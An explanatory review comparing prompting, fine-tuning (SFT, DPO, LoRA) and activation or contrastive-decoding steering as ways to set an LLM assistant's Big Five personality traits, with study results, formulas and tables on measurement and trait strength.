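# Prompting, fine-tuning and neuron-level intervention as ways to steer an assistant's personality traits

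## What it means to set an assistant's personality, and the three places to do it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues, one fragment at a time. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is an LLM trained further to answer people's requests. Assistants differ in personality, for example in how chatty they are or how much they hedge. Developers often want to choose that personality for a tutor, a game character or a customer-service agent, and they can do so in three ways. They can describe the personality in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. They can train the model further on examples of that personality. Or they can leave the prompt and the trained model unchanged and alter the numbers the model computes while it writes.

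### What "personality" means here

Psychologists use "personality" to mean a person's characteristic style of thinking, feeling and behaving. A chatbot's users see only text, so for a language model the word can only mean a measurable pattern in the model's answers, with no claim about an inner life. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) applied the standards of human personality testing to 18 models and called the result "synthetic" personality to distinguish it from the human kind. TIME (2026) raised the question of whether AI systems possess the traits they simulate, but steering methods can be compared without answering it.

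Even the thinner notion has critics. In *LLMs Aren’t Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked the research on language models against six properties that psychologists expect of a trait: it is internal to the person, fairly stable over time, consistent across situations, different from one individual to the next, relevant to behaviour, and a fitting summary of that behaviour. They conclude that language models fully meet none of the six. Some of their evidence is mixed, but the evidence on consistency across situations is mostly negative, since test scores change with the wording of the prompt, the persona it assigns, and the conversational partner.

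This is damaging for anyone who wants to know what a model is "really like", but it is close to a precondition for setting a model's personality, since nobody could steer a model whose scores never moved. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, also contrasts stable human dispositions with a synthetic personality that prompts can readily change. Zierahn and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the tests may capture malleable patterns of behaviour that matter to users.

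Some consistency is still necessary. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears when the test items, the framing or the task change. If a prompt makes a model agree strongly with "I am talkative" but leaves its emails as dry as before, users wouldn't call that model extraverted.

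### The Big Five

Most research on steering personality uses the Big Five, which scores people from low to high on five continuous dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN for short). The scheme rests partly on the idea that languages have words for the differences between people that matter most. Psychologists found the dimensions by looking for adjectives that go together when people rate one another. This makes the scheme a good fit for language models, which learn from text full of such adjectives.

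The adjectives in the table come from the list Serapio-García and colleagues used in their prompts. The facets, or narrower components, come from *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which presents one of the internal methods.

| Trait | Low pole | High pole | Some facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | uncreative, uninquisitive | creative, curious | imagination, adventurousness |
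| Conscientiousness | irresponsible, lazy | responsible, hardworking | orderliness, self-discipline |
| Extraversion | silent, unenergetic | talkative, energetic | gregariousness, cheerfulness |
| Agreeableness | unaltruistic, uncooperative | altruistic, cooperative | trust, modesty |
| Neuroticism | easygoing, emotionally stable | anxious, emotionally unstable | anxiety, anger |

To illustrate openness, Deng and colleagues gave their human annotators the example of someone who has moved home after college, is about to start a new chapter in life, and is asked what they would like to do next. A very open person, they suggest, may feel inspired and motivated, while a less open one may lean towards uncertainty. An assistant high in openness might reply that it wants to learn Portuguese, take up pottery and accept the first odd job that comes along. One low in openness might say it wants its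 old room back, steady work and a predictable few months.

Researchers use *trait expression* to mean how strongly such answers show a trait. In the studies that Zierahn and colleagues survey, models tend to score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism before any steering, with mixed results for extraversion. A method therefore has little room to show an effect if it aims to raise agreeableness, and much more if it aims to lower it.

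### From prompt to answer, and where each method acts

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next.

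A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the values it computes afresh for every token. A *neuron* here means one unit of a feed-forward layer. It combines the incoming vector with one column of weights and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, which gives a single value per token.

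Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compress the process into one line that also shows where someone can interfere with it:

*wₜ = f(c, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)*

Here *wₜ* is the next token, *c* is the context (the system prompt and the user's request), the other *w*'s are the tokens the model has already written, and *f* is the model.

Prompting changes *c* but not *f*. The simplest form is an adjective prompt, such as "you are an extraverted person". A few-shot prompt adds example answers that show the trait.

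Fine-tuning changes the weights inside *f*. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example dialogues that show the trait. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Often they freeze the original weights and train only a LoRA adapter, a small matrix update added to those weights. They can then store, rescale or remove the adapter.

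The third approach edits the activations as the model writes, leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. Researchers either turn chosen neurons up or down, or add a steering vector to the residual stream. They usually compute this vector by taking the average activation in text that shows the trait and subtracting the average in text that does not.

Prompting, fine-tuning and neuron-level intervention all change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Neuron-level intervention edits these numbers directly, while a new prompt or new weights change them indirectly. The methods also differ in how long the change lasts. A prompt works only while it remains in the text the model reads, a weight change persists until somebody undoes it, and an internal edit lasts only as long as the software running the model keeps applying it.

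### Who can use which method

Anyone who can type into a chat window can prompt, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe prompting as the most accessible method. It also works on closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. For example, Serapio-García and colleagues steered OpenAI's GPT-4o with prompts alone.

Fine-tuning requires either a copy of the weights, which developers of open-weight models offer for download, or a provider that will train a private version of its model on a customer's examples. Editing activations requires access to the model's computation while it runs. Ordinary chat windows and text interfaces don't provide this access, so the user has to run an open-weight model on suitable software or find a provider that offers it.

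Fine-tuning a small model or editing its neurons takes modest computing power, so the main obstacle is getting access to the model. Deng and colleagues, who worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters (weights), ran their experiments on a single data-centre graphics card. Supervised fine-tuning took 0.26 seconds per question over 36,000 questions, or about 2.6 hours. Their search for trait-related neurons took 0.11 seconds per question, or a little over an hour. These times exclude producing the questions. Editing the neurons then raised the time per answer only slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09 seconds.

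Comparing all three approaches on the same model also requires access to its weights, so Deng and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues used three with 4 to 8 billion and one with 70 billion. It is an open question how far results on small open models apply to the closed assistants that most people use.

### How researchers measure a trait

The most familiar instrument is the self-report questionnaire, in which the model rates its agreement with statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 to 5. Serapio-García and colleagues used two inventories written for people, one of 300 items and one of 44, and presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the five options instead of having it write a reply. They also varied the surrounding text, with 50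 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five ways of listing the options, which produced 1,250 response profiles per model. For GPT-4o, the scores on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. For Llama 2 70B in its base form, before any training to follow instructions, the correlation was zero, so its scores were uninformative. Even when two questionnaires agree, some items, such as "I leave my belongings around", make no sense for a program, as Zierahn and colleagues point out. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also cites evidence that models shift towards socially desirable answers when the context reveals that the questions are a test.

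Open answers come closer to what a user sees. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues this and proposes judging models on realistic replies to real queries. An LLM judge, a second language model that follows a written rubric, usually scores the answers. Deng and colleagues put about 90 situational questions per trait to each steered model and had ChatGPT rate every answer from 1 to 5 for the trait and, separately, for fluency. They added the average trait ratings for the two poles of each trait, so a method that could make the model fully extraverted and fully introverted on demand would score 10. Their guidelines for writing questions reject one in which "you opened up quickly" to a friend about films, because it presupposes extraverted behaviour. The rubric gives the top mark to the strongest display of the trait, so a caricature can outscore a believable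 character.

People can do the scoring instead, at greater expense. Deng and colleagues had five judges rank the answers that five methods gave to 200 questions. Pairs of judges agreed 65% to 87% of the time on which of two answers ranked higher, where chance would give 50%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores for emotional steering with those of human annotators. The two sets of scores put the methods in much the same order, though the absolute scores varied from one annotator to another.

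A classifier trained on human writing can score traits without asking a model or a panel for an opinion. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained one on human-written essays to infer a score for each trait from a text. They concede that it may misjudge text unlike those essays, and an assistant's answers are often unlike them. Serapio-García and colleagues had models write social media posts and scored the posts with an existing research tool, Apply Magic Sauce. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with the scores of their posts at 0.67 on average, against 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the same prompts, spread over nine levels of each trait, shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the higher correlation mainly shows that both followed the prompts. It is much weaker evidence about a model that nobody has steered. Different instruments can disagree about the same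 steered model, so a claim that one method works better than another needs to include the name of the test.

### Where the methods part

A designer who wants a more extraverted or more anxious assistant will first care about strength, meaning how clearly the trait shows and whether the method can reach a pole far from the model's default, such as disagreeableness. Often the designer wants a particular amount of a trait, such as only slight anxiety. They can adjust the amount by changing the adverbs in a prompt, the length of fine-tuning, or the steering coefficient, which is the number that multiplies a steering vector. Trait expression may or may not change smoothly with these settings.

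Most characters also combine traits. A warm but scatterbrained shopkeeper, for example, needs high agreeableness and low conscientiousness. Serapio-García and colleagues note that the Big Five traits are weakly correlated with one another in people's questionnaire answers and writing. Changing one trait may therefore change another.

Changing an assistant's personality can also damage its other abilities. A tutor made to sound anxious, for example, should still do arithmetic correctly. Researchers test for damage with general benchmarks such as IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They also rate coherence, meaning how fluent and logically connected an answer is. Finally, a trait may be unstable, showing in the first reply but fading when the user rewords a question or changes the subject. Over a long conversation, the model's whole expressed character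 can shift, which researchers call persona drift.

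## The case for prompting: naming the trait in adjectives

People who favour prompting point first to how little work it takes. To make a tutor more cheerful, a developer writes a sentence, and to tone the cheerfulness down they edit it. They don't have to collect training dialogues. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) contrasts this with a model fine-tuned on a cheerful persona, which may stay equally upbeat until somebody retrains it. A company with fifty game characters can store them as fifty paragraphs and switch between them from one conversation to the next. The same paragraphs work in a chat window, through a paid API or on a laptop.

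Non-specialists can also read a prompt. A school that buys a tutoring assistant can check that the instructions describe it as patient. It can't do that with a LoRA adapter or a steering vector, which are long lists of numbers. This check shows only what the developer requested, so the school still has to test the tutor.

A more theoretical argument comes from *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which points out that web text mixes the words of people with many different personalities. A model trained on this text should be able to imitate any of them, even if its default answers resemble an average person's. The paper describes the personality that a prompt brings out as "possessed but not expressed" beforehand. If this is right, a developer only needs to tell a model which kind of person to imitate, not teach it how anxious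 people, for example, write.

### Nine levels of an adjective

Serapio-García and colleagues built a graded method on this idea. They started from 70 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had arranged in opposing pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative", to mark the poles of each Big Five trait. They matched these to the 30 facets in their main questionnaire, and a specialist in psychological testing wrote extra adjectives for the facets that Goldberg's list didn't cover. The final list has 104 adjectives in 52 pairs, from 9 for extraversion to 12 for openness.

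Qualifiers borrowed from questionnaire answer scales then set the strength of the trait. Levels 1 to 4 are "extremely silent", "very silent", "silent" and "a bit silent". Level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative", and levels 6 to 9 go from "a bit talkative" to "extremely talkative".

Every prompt begins "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description:". A short biography comes next, for example "I like to remodel homes", and then the adjectives. For extraversion, the template gives these endings at the bottom, middle and top of the scale:

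| Level | End of the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | I'm extremely introverted, extremely unenergetic, extremely silent, extremely timid, extremely inactive, extremely unassertive, and extremely unadventurous. |
| 5 | I'm neither introverted nor extraverted, neither unenergetic nor energetic, neither silent nor talkative, neither timid nor bold, neither inactive nor active, neither unassertive nor assertive, and neither unadventurous nor adventurous. |
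| 9 | I'm extremely extraverted, extremely energetic, extremely talkative, extremely bold, extremely active, extremely assertive, and extremely adventurous. |

The repetition is unnatural in a self-description, but it has a purpose. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), which reuses the list for system prompts, cites Goldberg's work for the claim that a few typical adjectives capture most of what a trait covers. Goldberg's evidence came from people's ratings of people, so researchers have to test whether the adjectives also work on a language model.

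Serapio-García and colleagues tested this on twelve models trained to follow instructions. They combined five traits, nine levels of each trait and 50 biographies into 2,250 prompts, and each model answered the 300-item questionnaire under every prompt. They then compared the requested levels with the measured scores using a rank correlation, which equals 1 if a higher requested level always goes with a higher score. GPT-4o reached 0.96 to 0.98 on all five traits, and eleven of the twelve models averaged at least 0.80.

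A rank correlation reflects only order, though, so it can be high for a model whose scores barely move. Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of 0.80 for extraversion, yet its median score rose only from 2.32 at level 1 to 3.10 at level 9, on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table gives the median scores at these two levels for five of the models, and its last column averages the change over all five traits.

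| Model | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.07 to 4.98 | 1.15 to 4.77 | 1.30 to 4.78 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 to 4.90 | 1.27 to 4.60 | 1.12 to 4.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1.07 to 4.72 | 1.45 to 4.46 | 1.44 to 4.03 | 3.14 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 1.32 to 3.87 | 2.97 to 3.50 | 2.18 to 3.18 | 1.55 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.32 to 3.10 | 2.75 to 3.44 | 2.62 to 3.25 | 0.78 |

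The adjectives also affected the social media posts written by the largest model in each of four families. Posts generally scored higher on a trait when the prompt set a higher level, with rank correlations averaging between 0.68 and 0.82 per model and a low of 0.47 for Flan-PaLM 540B on openness. That model's posts at the highest level of neuroticism were full of words such as "hate", "depressed" and "nervous", while those at the lowest level favoured "happy" and "relaxing". But "depressed", "nervous" and "happy" are also on the adjective list, so some of the effect may come from the model repeating words from the prompt rather than writing as an anxious person would.

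The list also has some odd definitions, such as including "unintelligent" and "socially conservative" among its words for low openness. When Flan-PaLM 540B wrote posts at the lowest level of openness, some expressed conservative political views. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that biased training data may be responsible, but the adjectives may be a simpler explanation. Anyone who reads the list can at least notice the problem and delete the words, which supports the argument about auditing.

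A peer-reviewed version of the study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Developers released the models between 2022 and 2024 and have since replaced them several times, so the scores don't describe current models. The advantage of large models over small ones in the same family is more likely to carry over, though we can't infer the size of the effect in a current assistant from these scores.

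### Descriptions, examples and numbers

A prompt can describe a character with a single adjective or a list of them. Jiang and colleagues proposed a richer prompt, called Personality Prompting, or P². The developer picks keywords for the trait, drawing on psychological research. A language model then expands them into a short description of a person with that trait, which becomes the prompt. For example, "outgoing" and "energetic" might become a description of someone who starts conversations with strangers and gets restless on a quiet evening. The method therefore uses the model's own knowledge both to write the description and to act on it. Jiang and colleagues report that P² worked both on their questionnaire, the Machine Personality Inventory, and on short written scenarios.

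Other researchers wanted finer control than a description gives. In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods based on the Big Five offer broad dimensions and no precise way to set intensity. Cho and Cheong's Big5-Scaler addresses this problem by putting numbers in the prompt. The prompt describes people with a high extraversion score as outgoing and enthusiastic, then adds a line such as "Your extraversion score is 7 out of 10." The "simple" version does this for the five traits, the "specific" version for 30 facets, and a third version combines the two. The top of the scale can be 10, 25, 50 or 100.

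Cho and Cheong compared these prompts on Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, aiming to raise each trait as far as possible. The scores below are averages on the 1,000-item version of the Machine Personality Inventory, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 3.97 | 3.61 | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.01 |
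| One adjective | 3.17 | 3.19 | 2.85 | 3.11 | 2.83 |
| P² description | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.86 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Big5-Scaler, simple | 4.26 | 4.19 | 4.37 | 4.03 | 2.73 |

The one-adjective prompt lowered every trait it was meant to raise, including extraversion by a full point. P² scored higher than no prompt only on agreeableness. Big5-Scaler raised every trait except neuroticism, which no method raised. Cho and Cheong suspect that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. Their results on three newer models make this less convincing, because those models' neuroticism scores closely followed the requested number. Alpaca may be a poor test case. Even without a personality prompt, its answers to items about the same trait varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.65 on a five-point scale, so the baseline is unreliable. These results therefore don't show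 that P² fails in general.

Cho and Cheong tested the newer models (Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 14B and a Mistral model of 25 billion parameters) by setting one trait to each of ten values from 0 to 90 and holding the other four at 50. The correlation between the requested value and the questionnaire score usually exceeded 0.85, but the scores were often far from the requested values. When the researchers gave 50 simulated characters random values for all five traits, the root mean squared error was about 21 points out of 100 for the best combination of model and prompt, and about 30 for Llama 3.

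The traits were also hard to see in conversation. Pairs of characters with random profiles talked for 20 turns, and other language models judged which character had more of a given trait, or whether they were about equal. The judges were right 35% to 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some pairs must have had similar profiles, which makes the task harder, but the result is still much weaker than the questionnaire correlations suggest.

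A prompt can also include examples. There is little evidence on few-shot prompts for personality. The closest comes from *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used a benchmark that adds statements of a persona's views to the prompt and measures how far the model's answers shift, across 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and attitudes to risk. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.60 out of 1 with one statement and 0.85 with five.

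### Giving a prompt a numerical strength

Dong and colleagues mainly wanted to solve a different problem. Developers train assistants to be helpful and knowledgeable, and this training can overpower a prompt that describes someone who is neither. In their example, someone asks a model playing a six-year-old for the melting point of iron, and it answers with exactly 1,538 degrees Celsius. A developer can describe the child in more detail, but an ordinary prompt has no setting for how firmly the model should stick to the role.

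Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, adds such a setting. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The software runs the model twice at each step, once with the target prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then combines the two sets of scores:

*p* = softmax(*s* + *α*(*s* − *d*))

Here *s* is the set of scores under the target prompt and *d* is the set under the default prompt. Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The difference *s* − *d* is what the target prompt changes, and the strength *α* sets how much of that difference to add to *s*. At *α* = 0, the model behaves as it would with the target prompt alone.

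Suppose a designer wants an anxious assistant, and the reply can open with either "Certainly" or "Um". Under the anxious prompt "Certainly" scores 3 and "Um" scores 2, while under the default prompt they score 4 and 0. With *α* = 0, "Um" is more likely than it was under the default prompt, but the model still opens with "Certainly" 73% of the time. With *α* = 1, the scores become 3 + (3 − 4) = 2 for "Certainly" and 2 + (2 − 0) = 4 for "Um", and the model opens with "Um" 88% of the time.

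On the persona benchmark, *α* = 2 raised the one-statement score of all five models that Dong and colleagues tested, for example from 0.60 to 0.73 for Qwen-2.5-7B. They say that this lets one statement achieve what would otherwise take several, but their results support only a weaker claim, because five statements at ordinary strength scored higher than one at *α* = 2 in every model. Writing four more statements is therefore the better first step when the developer can do so.

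The method has a clearer advantage when the persona conflicts with the assistant's training. Qwen-2.5-14B got 91% of maths problems right while playing a student who struggles with maths, but only 11% at *α* = 2. The same setting cut its accuracy as a strong student from 92.5% to 75.5%, so the extra strength damaged a skill the prompt called for. On IFEval, *α* = 1 improved strict accuracy in all five models. The average gain was 3.1 points based on their individual scores, though the paper's text gives 5.2. At *α* = 2, four of the five models scored below their starting point.

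Contrastive decoding also loses some of prompting's advantages. It roughly doubles the computation. It also requires the model's logits, so people can't use it through a chat window, and Dong and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

### Wording, base models and better prompts

The main objection to prompting is that nobody can predict what a given prompt will do. In Cho and Cheong's results for Llama 3 8B on the longer of their two questionnaires, the simple prompt gave a correlation of −0.24 between requested and measured openness, so requests for more openness went with slightly lower scores. The specific prompt, which describes the facets, raised the correlation to 0.89. For conscientiousness, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.03. A developer who had tested only openness would have chosen the prompt that fails on conscientiousness.

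The best wording also depends on the model. Longer prompts were usually more accurate on Llama 3, and short ones on Phi-4 and Mistral. With small models the wording may hardly matter, since even "extremely" moved Mistral 7B Instruct by less than a point on average.

Defenders reply that many of these failures come from poor prompts, and that better ones narrow the gap. The persona benchmark supports this: the five models scored between 0.60 and 0.83 with one statement, and between 0.85 and 0.93 with five. Part of this narrowing is due to the maximum score of 1, but the weakest model gained the most. Contrastive decoding can also reduce the effect of wording. Dong and colleagues reworded the IFEval instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, and strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8%. With contrastive decoding at *α* = 1, it ranged from 65.0% to 68.6%, and the wording that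 had done worst did best. Those instructions covered things like format and length, so the result may not apply to personality.

Finding a better prompt takes work, however. Cho and Cheong tried 36 combinations of model, prompt and scale, with 50 simulated characters for each. That is still much less work than collecting training data, and it requires no access to the weights, but it weakens the claim that prompting needs no setup. A developer who relies on a closed model may also have to repeat the search whenever the provider replaces the model.

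## The case for fine-tuning: training the trait into the weights

Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves by default, whereas a prompted personality lasts only as long as the prompt is in place. A tutor fine-tuned to be patient should be patient even when its only input is a pupil's question.

Advocates also argue that examples teach a trait better than a label does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, object to prompts such as "You are the life of the party" because they describe human behaviour that doesn't apply to a language model. Even a label such as "extraverted" leaves the model to fill in the details, and they warn that the result can be a caricature. Thousands of example replies show the model details that few people would think to put in a prompt, such as how often an extravert asks a question back or how they turn down an invitation.

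A trained trait should also be harder for a user to override. An instruction like "stop pretending and be yourself" can compete equally with a prompt because both are text in the same conversation, but the user can't change the weights. A trained model still responds to what it reads, so it can still be pushed out of character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tried instructions of this kind in *Open Character Training* and found that their trained models stayed in character more reliably than prompted ones.

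Large AI companies use this approach. Maiya and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains character into its models, and that OpenAI trains its models to match a document listing the traits it wants. The companies haven't published the full details. *Lecture 13* (2026) of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training language models with feedback, describes character training as still largely unexplored in the public literature in mid-2026. The public evidence therefore comes from researchers working with fairly small open-weight models.

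### How examples change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works like a model's original training, but on a much smaller and more deliberate set of texts. Suppose a developer wants an anxious assistant. In one training example the user writes "Your train leaves at nine" and the assistant answers "What if I miss it?" The software gives the model the user's line and checks what probability the model assigns to "What", then to "if" after "What", and so on. It combines these probabilities into a single number, the loss:

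loss = −Σ log *p*(*wₜ* | *c*, *w₁*, …, *wₜ₋₁*)

Here *c* is the context and the *w*'s are the tokens of the example answer. The token "if" adds 3.9 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 2%, and 2.3 when the probability is 10%. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next example. The model uses the same weights for every request, so the worried tone can spread to topics that never came up in training. Unwanted habits spread in the same way, so if all the anxious examples are short, the model will also learn to write short answers.

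SFT shows a model what to write but never what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds this through its pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" answers:

loss = −log σ(*β*[(log *p*(chosen) − log *p₀*(chosen)) − (log *p*(rejected) − log *p₀*(rejected))])

The model in training assigns the probabilities *p*, and a frozen copy from before training assigns *p₀*. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. It is zero at the start, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training then raises the log probability of the chosen answer by 6 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 4, the bracket becomes 10, and with *β* = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31. With a larger *β*, a smaller shift gives the same loss, so the model stays closer to where it began.

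Either method can train a LoRA adapter instead of the full weights. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter produces a new matrix:

*W′* = *W* + *s*·*BA*

Training changes only *B* and *A*, which are much smaller than *W* because *B* has few columns and *A* has equally few rows. That number is the adapter's rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at rank 64 together contain about 524,000, or 3% as many. The product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the software can add it to *W* and run the model at its normal speed.

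The scale *s* is 1 if the developer uses the adapter as trained and 0 if they switch it off. (LoRA software also multiplies *BA* by a constant during training, which is treated here as part of *B*.) The scale can also take other values, which later became the basis for the most flexible version of the method.

### Learning from people's posts

Li and colleagues released BIG5-CHAT in October 2024. Its models are old by now, but the project was an early large test of whether training beats prompting on the Big Five. They wanted training dialogues that reflected how people with different personalities really write, so they started from 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with its writer's Big Five scores.

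For each trait, the researchers labelled the highest-scoring third of the posts "high" and the lowest-scoring third "low". They trained five copies of Llama 3 8B, one per trait, as "expert generators". Each learned to complete a post given the trait, the level and the post's first five words. One post begins "who's got time to eat?" and continues "I'll just have a can of frosting."

Facebook posts aren't conversations, however. To get dialogues, the researchers had the larger Llama 3 70B write replies in 10,000 everyday scenarios from SODA, a collection of dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated. At each token, the software added half of the generator's raw scores to those of the large model:

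*z* = *z*(large model) + 0.5·*z*(generator)

The large model kept the reply sensible while the generator shifted the wording towards the trait. Dong and colleagues later used a related method, contrastive decoding, in which the second set of scores comes from a different prompt instead of a different model. Each scenario produced ten replies, one for each pole of each trait, for a total of 100,000 short dialogues.

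In one scenario, Sharif has just helped Karis out of a difficult situation and asks how Karis is feeling. The highly agreeable Karis calls him an amazing friend. The disagreeable Karis says "Don't think this means I owe you anything" and accuses him of trying to win Karis's favor.

Models wrote these replies, and the Facebook posts influenced them only through the generators. The people who wrote the posts had a median age of 22. The generators conveyed the intended trait level more reliably than prompting did, at least when the task was hard. A classifier trained on the same posts recognised that level in 80.4% of the generators' posts, compared with 59.2% when GPT-4o-mini completed the same five-word openings. GPT-4o-mini reached 78.5% when it could write a whole post on the same topic.

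Two graduate students also compared 200 of the dialogue replies with replies from Llama 3 70B, which was given only a prompt naming the trait and level. On average, they judged the BIG5-CHAT reply more expressive of the trait in 50% of cases, less expressive in 10%, and tied in the rest. Their judgments of realism were similar. These are the best results for the dataset itself, but they come from only two judges.

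### What the trained models scored

Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3 8B and 70B on the dialogues, once with SFT and once with DPO. For DPO, the rejected answer was the reply from the opposite end of the trait in the same scenario, so a model being trained to be disagreeable was trained against the agreeable Karis's reply. Each run took about 24 hours on four graphics cards.

The table shows the 70B model's average questionnaire scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The first number in each cell is the average when the researchers asked for the high pole of a trait, and the second is the average when they asked for the low pole. Without any personality instructions, the model averaged 3.8 on the 44-item questionnaire and 3.5 on the 120-item one.

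| Method | 44 items | 120 items |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with ten example replies | 4.1 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 2.3 |
| Prompt naming the trait and level | 5.0 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| Prompt listing adjectives | 5.0 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| SFT | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| DPO | 5.0 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting. Training's whole advantage over the short prompt is 0.2 or 0.3 points at the low pole, because the short prompt already reaches the top of the scale at the high pole. The list of adjectives, which closely resembles the one from Serapio-García and colleagues, matches or beats both kinds of training. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the list and the questionnaires, since a model prompted with "I am talkative" will naturally answer that it is talkative. This is a fair objection to the adjective list, but it doesn't improve the trained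 models' results.

On the 8B model, training had even less of an advantage. The gap between the two poles on the longer questionnaire was 2.4 points with the short prompt, SFT or DPO, and 3.2 points with the adjective list.

There is a more serious problem with using these results as evidence that a trained model needs no reminder of its trait. During training, every dialogue came with a line that named the trait and its level, and the researchers kept that line when they tested the trained models. The tests therefore compared prompting alone with prompting plus training.

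One of their extra tests hints at how much the SFT model's personality depended on the prompt line naming the trait. When given ten example replies as its prompt, the model scored 4.2 and 2.1 on the shorter questionnaire, almost the same as the untrained model with ten examples. The ten-example prompt doesn't name the trait, and the researchers' description suggests that they left out the usual line that does. If so, most of the trained model's personality disappeared without that line. A simpler possibility is that ten long examples distracted the model from the questionnaire, as had already happened with the 8B model.

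Training did better on less direct measures. When the models wrote replies in new SODA scenarios, the researchers' classifier rated the intended traits as clearer with DPO than with prompting, and about equally clear with SFT and prompting. The classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the generators, so it probably favours models trained on the generators' output.

SFT did best on a different test, which measured whether the five traits vary together as they do in people. BIG5-CHAT compared the correlations between traits in each method's scores with those from about 619,000 human respondents. The distance from the human correlations, where 0 means identical, was 1.55 for SFT, 2.06 for DPO and 2.10 for prompting. The trained trait could also affect a model's reasoning scores. These results give some support to the idea that examples convey more about a trait than its label does,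 but they don't show whether a trained trait would appear without the label.

### A character with no prompt behind it

Maiya and colleagues designed their method to remove the label. They published it in November 2025 as the first open version of the character training that AI companies do in private. They applied its three stages to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

They first write a "constitution", a list of about ten statements in which the assistant describes its own character. The one for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. None of them corresponds to a Big Five trait, though the "remorseful" assistant, which constantly apologises and seeks reassurance, would presumably score high on neuroticism.

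The second stage is DPO, with a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, as the teacher. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher answers a large set of requests in character. To keep the teacher in character, the researchers begin its private reasoning with a sentence about wanting the response to fit its traits. The smaller model, the student, answers the same requests without instructions. The teacher's answers serve as the chosen responses and the student's as the rejected ones.

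Before training, the researchers delete the constitution and the teacher's reasoning, so each example contains only a user's request and the two answers. With no instruction to connect the new behaviour to, the student has to learn it as its ordinary way of answering. This is the main difference from BIG5-CHAT.

The requests come from LIMA, an existing set of general instructions, and from a set written for each constitution. The second set has several handwritten requests for every statement in the constitution, and many more that a language model wrote in imitation of them. Maiya and colleagues report that these tailored requests greatly reduced the amount of data they needed. They also added two terms to the DPO loss. The first is a small SFT loss on the chosen answers, which helps because DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers' probabilities, and that gap can widen even while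 both answers become less likely. The second penalises the model for straying too far from its original probabilities.

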